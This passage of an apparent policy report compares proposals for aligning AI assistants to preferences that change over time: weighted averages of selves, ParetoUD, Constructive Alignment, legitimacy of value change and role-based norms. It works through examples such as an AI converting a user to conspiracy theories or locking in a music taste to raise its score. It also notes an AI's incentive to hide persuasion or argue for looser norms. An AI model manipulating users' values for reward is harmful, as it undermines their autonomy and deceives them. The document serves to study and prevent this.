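Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts almost no limits on the weights, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. He gives past selves weight when the present self justly benefits from their sacrifices. Suppose a woman went without holidays for ten years to save for a bookshop and would now rather buy a boat. Her earlier self made the sacrifices that produced the savings, so her old wish for a bookshop should carry some weight in how she spends them. An assistant that served only her current preference would have no reason to mention the bookshop.

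He also argues for giving more weight to selves that resemble the present one, for instance in their memories and values. This makes people less likely to abandon their values whenever different ones would be easier to satisfy.

Weighting tastes by similarity works badly in a cycle, though. In a wide year, the coat buyer's taste is closer to the one she will have in two years than to next year's. If she therefore gives wide tastes a weight of 0.7, the wide coat scores 7.6 and beats the plain one. A year later, the same reasoning gives the narrow coat 7.6. Her answer depends on when the assistant asks, as it did when the assistant followed her current choices.

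Burri objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance because it leaves people free to set the weights. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should commit, because his present self is closer to him. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and would prefer charity later. The same argument favours the portraits, but it seems at least as reasonable to give her later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows either choice. Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. Someone thinking about a pension can leave the weights vague, but a developer has to put numbers into the software.

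Averaging also requires a common scale. Suppose one rating point in a narrow year is worth k points in a wide year. With equal weights, the plain coat wins only if k is between 0.6 and about 1.67. Doubling k has the same effect on the result as doubling the weight of the narrow taste, so a disagreement about how much a self should count can look the same as a disagreement about how strongly it feels.

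One convention Pettigrew discusses, the zero-one rule, gives each self's best option 1 and its worst 0. On the coat buyer's usual ratings, this still favours the plain coat. But suppose she hardly cares about clothes in narrow years and rates the narrow coat 7, the plain one 6.9 and the wide one 6.8. On the raw ratings, the wide coat now wins, averaging 8.4 to the plain coat's 6.95. Under the zero-one rule, the plain coat wins by 0.56 to 0.5, so she would wear a coat she likes less this year to avoid a disappointment next year that she would barely notice.

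Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that a person's preferences at different times are clearly comparable. They also object that dividing someone into selves ignores the practical unity that makes her one person. Someone who saves, makes promises and plans is acting as one person over time, and she may not think of her future self as another party to bargain with.

Another objection, raised in different forms by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Sarah Moss, is that people can't adequately predict how an experience they have never had will change their values. This is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to become a parent, but it matters much less for the coat buyer, who has been through both phases several times and has records of past purchases.

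### When the AI chooses the voters

A person using Pettigrew's rule might change her future values through her own choices, as Aneri would by joining the police, but an AI using the rule on her behalf could change them deliberately. If the coat buyer's assistant keeps her from losing her taste for wide coats, her selves in both years prefer the wide coat, and its average rises from 6 to 10. A government could similarly win elections by granting citizenship only to its supporters.

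Designers could remove this advantage by counting every self the person might become, even those she never becomes. But this could lead an AI to turn someone like Bob into a conspiracy theorist. His normal self rates doing nothing at 10 and seeing conspiracy theories at −100, while his converted self rates doing nothing at −100 and seeing the theories at 100. With equal weights, doing nothing averages −45 and showing him the theories averages 0. The system would therefore convert him even if it planned only one step ahead, because it counts the preferences of a self that would exist only if he were converted. To protect Bob, designers would have to give his normal self more than about 65 per cent of the weight.

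They could instead count only the selves she would have had without the AI, which would keep the converted Bob from voting. But this would also exclude people changed by a good tutor, no matter how glad they were about the change, and it requires defining what would have happened without the AI.

### Acting only when every self agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that needs no weights and no common scale. They call it ParetoUD, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π when the person's cognitive state θ does all the rating. The policy passes if

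EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

for every reachable θ, where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. A state is reachable if some policy could bring the person into it. If several policies pass, the rule discards any for which another passing policy is rated at least as highly by every state and more highly by at least one. No self can then be worse off, by its own standards, than if the system had not acted. None of the other seven objectives that Carroll and co-authors compare can guarantee this.

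The rule forbids influencing Bob, because his normal self vetoes the conspiracy theories, and Diana, because her tired self vetoes the nudges to exercise. It can permit influence in easier cases. For example, a tutor may teach a child piano if she wants the lessons beforehand and is glad of them at every later stage. But the tutor may not teach her if the lessons could also produce a bored teenager who wished they had never begun, because that possible teenager has a veto.

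More persuasive systems face more vetoes because they can bring people into more states. An AI that could talk someone into almost any outlook would be allowed to do almost nothing for her. This may be a reasonable precaution, but it would also stop the AI from helping with things she has always wanted. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if every useful action is vetoed, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

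Kanwal and Tran expect the rule to recommend inaction in many real situations. Inaction always passes because the rule compares it with itself, so every self rates the two equally. Kanwal and Tran say it passes because it leaves preferences unchanged, which isn't quite right, since the coat buyer's taste changes even if nobody does anything.

The actions the rule permits depend heavily on what would happen if the assistant did nothing. In the coat case, the assistant can buy one of the three coats or do nothing.

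| If the assistant does nothing | Coats that pass |
|---|---|
| She has no coat, which both tastes rate 0 | Wide, plain and narrow |
| She keeps an old plain coat | Plain |
| She buys herself a wide coat | Wide |

When all three coats pass, the rule gives no way to choose between them, because each is better than any other by at least one of her tastes. In the last row, the result again depends on the date, since in a narrow year she would buy herself a narrow coat.

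Unanimity stops the circle of homes if the woman would stay where she is when her assistant does nothing. Suppose she lives in the flat. The self that is used to the cottage ranks the house last, so it vetoes a move to the house. Her present self ranks the cottage last, so it vetoes a move there. The same thing happens if she starts in the house or the cottage. She saves the cost of moving, but only because the rule favours wherever she already lives, and she will still want to move. If she would move even without the assistant's help, she will keep going round the circle when it does nothing.

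### Rules for how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran would govern AI's influence on people instead of trying to prevent it. Their approach, Constructive Alignment, borrows from control theory, in which engineers steer a changing system while keeping it within limits. At time t the system consists of the state of the world xₜ, the person's preferences θₜ, from momentary wants to abstract values, and her beliefs bₜ. Two inputs affect what happens next: the AI's action aₜ, and the interaction design mₜ, which covers how the AI presents options and asks questions. The next state follows the probability distribution

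P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Separating aₜ from mₜ helps to assign responsibility. If a music app keeps someone listening until two in the morning, the cause might be the songs its algorithm picks or the designers' decision to play the next song automatically.

The AI tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period. It can only estimate her well-being, and it has to respect five conditions.

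| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction, at the end, with how things went |
| Bounded influence | The size and speed of changes in her preferences, compared with a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The loss of future options while the AI is unsure what she wants |

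The coherence condition can reward the wrong change. Suppose Alice would choose a burger 90 per cent of the time if she followed her momentary wants, and 10 per cent of the time if she followed her concern for health. This 80-point gap closes if she stops craving burgers or if she stops caring about her health. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone whose long hours at work undermine the family they are meant to support, and they assume that the practical goal should give way to the deeper commitment. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence, one measure they suggest, is symmetric, so it scores both ways of closing the gap equally. The limit on influence would have to stop an assistant from soothing away Alice's worries about her health.

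Reflective endorsement depends on when the period ends, because the coat buyer's opinion of a wide coat changes every year. Kanwal and Tran mention assessing endorsement over a window of time instead. A two-year window would cover both her tastes.

Empowerment is the most useful of the conditions for handling cycles, because it applies when preferences are unstable over the relevant period. The assistant could hire a coat for each year, or buy one that the shop will take back. Hiring scores 6 points more than the plain coat over two years, so it is worthwhile if the extra cost matters less to her than those 6 points. The woman in the flat could rent the house before selling anything. But keeping options open isn't always better, because friendships and careers often depend on commitments that are hard to undo.

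Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict and influence, which baseline to use and how much of each problem to tolerate. They present the five conditions as one possible set and argue that systems with more influence need stronger guarantees. But until someone makes these choices, nobody can tell whether a given assistant complies. Loose enough limits would permit almost anything, and a limit of zero on influence would keep the user's expected preferences on the baseline.

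### Legitimate and illegitimate change

*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that human values are malleable, and is part of a series of essays on what this means for AI. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI should therefore neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

Legitimacy here concerns how a change came about, whatever the new values are. Ammann compares three people who all end up loving jazz. One suspects he is missing something, spends weeks listening closely and could stop whenever he liked. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. A third has no view about jazz until a recommender system fills their feed with videos about it. The first change seems legitimate and the second doesn't. Ammann suggests that legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the process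 and could slow, stop or redirect it. The third case is unclear by that standard, since the listener chose to watch but did not set out to change, and recommender systems can encourage compulsive use.

This gives designers a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently even though their ratings are identical. If Diana asked for the trainer and can switch it off, she has much more control over the change than Bob. The test is less convincing for changes that nobody can stop halfway. A woman who has a child after years of careful thought can't reverse the decision if she dislikes how it is changing her values, but few people would call the change illegitimate.

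Fashion is in the same grey area as the recommender. The coat buyer may just have seen a lot of wide coats. If both her tastes arose in an acceptable way, legitimacy gives her assistant no reason to prefer one to the other. It does give the assistant a reason not to keep her preferring wide coats without her knowledge, because she could not correct a process she had not noticed.

Investigators can check some of what the test requires, such as whether a person knew about the influence, whether she could switch it off and how many people did. It is harder to tell whether she felt free to switch it off. A legitimacy score might also distort what it measures. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which explicit measures such as school grades draw attention away from things they don't capture, such as curiosity. Developers trying to meet a target score might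 add a prominent "stop" button and pay less attention to whether anyone feels able to press it.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system to norms suited to its social role. They point out that developers partly do this already. The people who rate answers for RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it.

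For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays neutral about which option is best. It lets the person's values change in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them, and it respects other people's interests.

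A good assistant might therefore show the coat buyer her old receipts, mention the plain coat and buy whichever coat she chose. Her choice would still depend on the year, but the assistant would follow the same procedure each time. Alice's case is harder because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to respect a person's autonomy, but also say that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. The first principle favours ordering the burger, while the second may favour refusing. Giving the assistant a narrower role can help. A restaurant's ordering system should sell her the burger, while an assistant she hired to keep her on a diet should at least remind her why she hired it.

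The same paper describes a way to weaken the incentive to influence people. If an assistant adds up its rewards across all instructions, and some instructions earn more than others, it gains by persuading its user to give the ones that earn more. Building on work by Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and co-authors suggest letting the assistant rank plans only against others in which the same instructions apply at the same times, so it would have no preference between plans with different sequences of instructions.

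Designers could try treating tastes this way. Over six months, the music app scored 54 by following the listener between jazz and folk, and 57.5 by holding her taste on jazz. An app with these incomplete preferences would compare its options for her natural sequence of tastes and find that following her was best. The higher score would give it no reason to hold her taste on jazz, because that plan belongs to a different sequence. But it would have no reason to avoid that plan either, so it would still need a rule against holding her taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is unclear how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

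### Who sets the standards, and whether they last

All these proposals move part of the problem from the person's preferences to somebody's standards. With Pettigrew's average, the person could set the weights herself, but it would be her current self who set them. With ParetoUD, a designer decides what counts as doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran's proposal requires someone to set the limits, and Ammann's requires someone to judge unclear cases.

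Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its norms. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where negotiation is impractical, designers could use the norms people would have agreed on. If people can't agree and the system hardly affects anyone but its user, each person can use their own norms. The agreement has to be fair, which is difficult when one party builds the system and the others only use it. The coat buyer's future self also has a stake, but she can't take part in the negotiation.

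Standards for acceptable influence also change. Cigarette companies once advertised on television in many countries that now forbid it, and Kanwal and Tran note that public health campaigns treat the wish to smoke as a legitimate thing to change. This change in standards may be moral progress, but other standards could move back and forth. An assistant that followed current norms might then hide its persuasion in one decade and disclose it in the next. People negotiating the norms may also ask AI systems for advice, and a system that would score better under looser norms has an incentive to argue for them. People would need a standard to judge whether that influence was legitimate, and it might be the same standard they are negotiating.

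Slower procedures offer some protection against swings in preferences. Sweden's parliament, for example, has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. A similar rule for AI norms would block a brief enthusiasm but do less against a swing that lasted ten years. It would also delay good changes, so a strict version could lock in today's mistakes about influence.

The proposals do differently on the tests that this report applied to single targets.

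| Proposal | Does it give an answer in a cycle? | Does it reward influence? | What is hard to learn or decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes, once someone sets the weights | Yes, unless designers fix in advance which selves count | Weights and a common scale |
| ParetoUD | Sometimes, but it favours what would happen anyway | Only if no reachable self objects | The ratings of selves that may never exist |
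| Constructive Alignment | It favours options that are easy to reverse | It can, within limits | The layers, the baseline and the limits |
| Legitimate change | Not if both tastes are legitimate | It has no score of its own, but forbids illegitimate influence | How free the person was |
| Role-based norms | They settle how to help, but not always what to choose | That depends on how designers score compliance | Whose norms to use when people disagree |

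Current choices are easier to learn than anything in the last column. The average handles the coat better than current choices do, but only because someone has already decided how much next year's taste matters. Role-based norms are easier to audit than the other proposals, because an auditor can read a conversation and check whether the assistant disclosed what it knew and accepted the person's decision. The auditor doesn't need to know what she will want in two years, but might miss influence that built up over months if they read only one conversation.

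Designers could combine the proposals, since each has a different weakness. A legitimacy test could decide which selves get a vote, so that an AI could not add votes by converting people. The assistant could then compare the coats by averaging across those selves, and role-based norms could require it to explain the result and let the buyer overrule it. In a wide year, it might tell her that the plain coat does best over two years if both tastes count equally, and ask whether she wants to count them equally, but she might say no and buy the wide coat.
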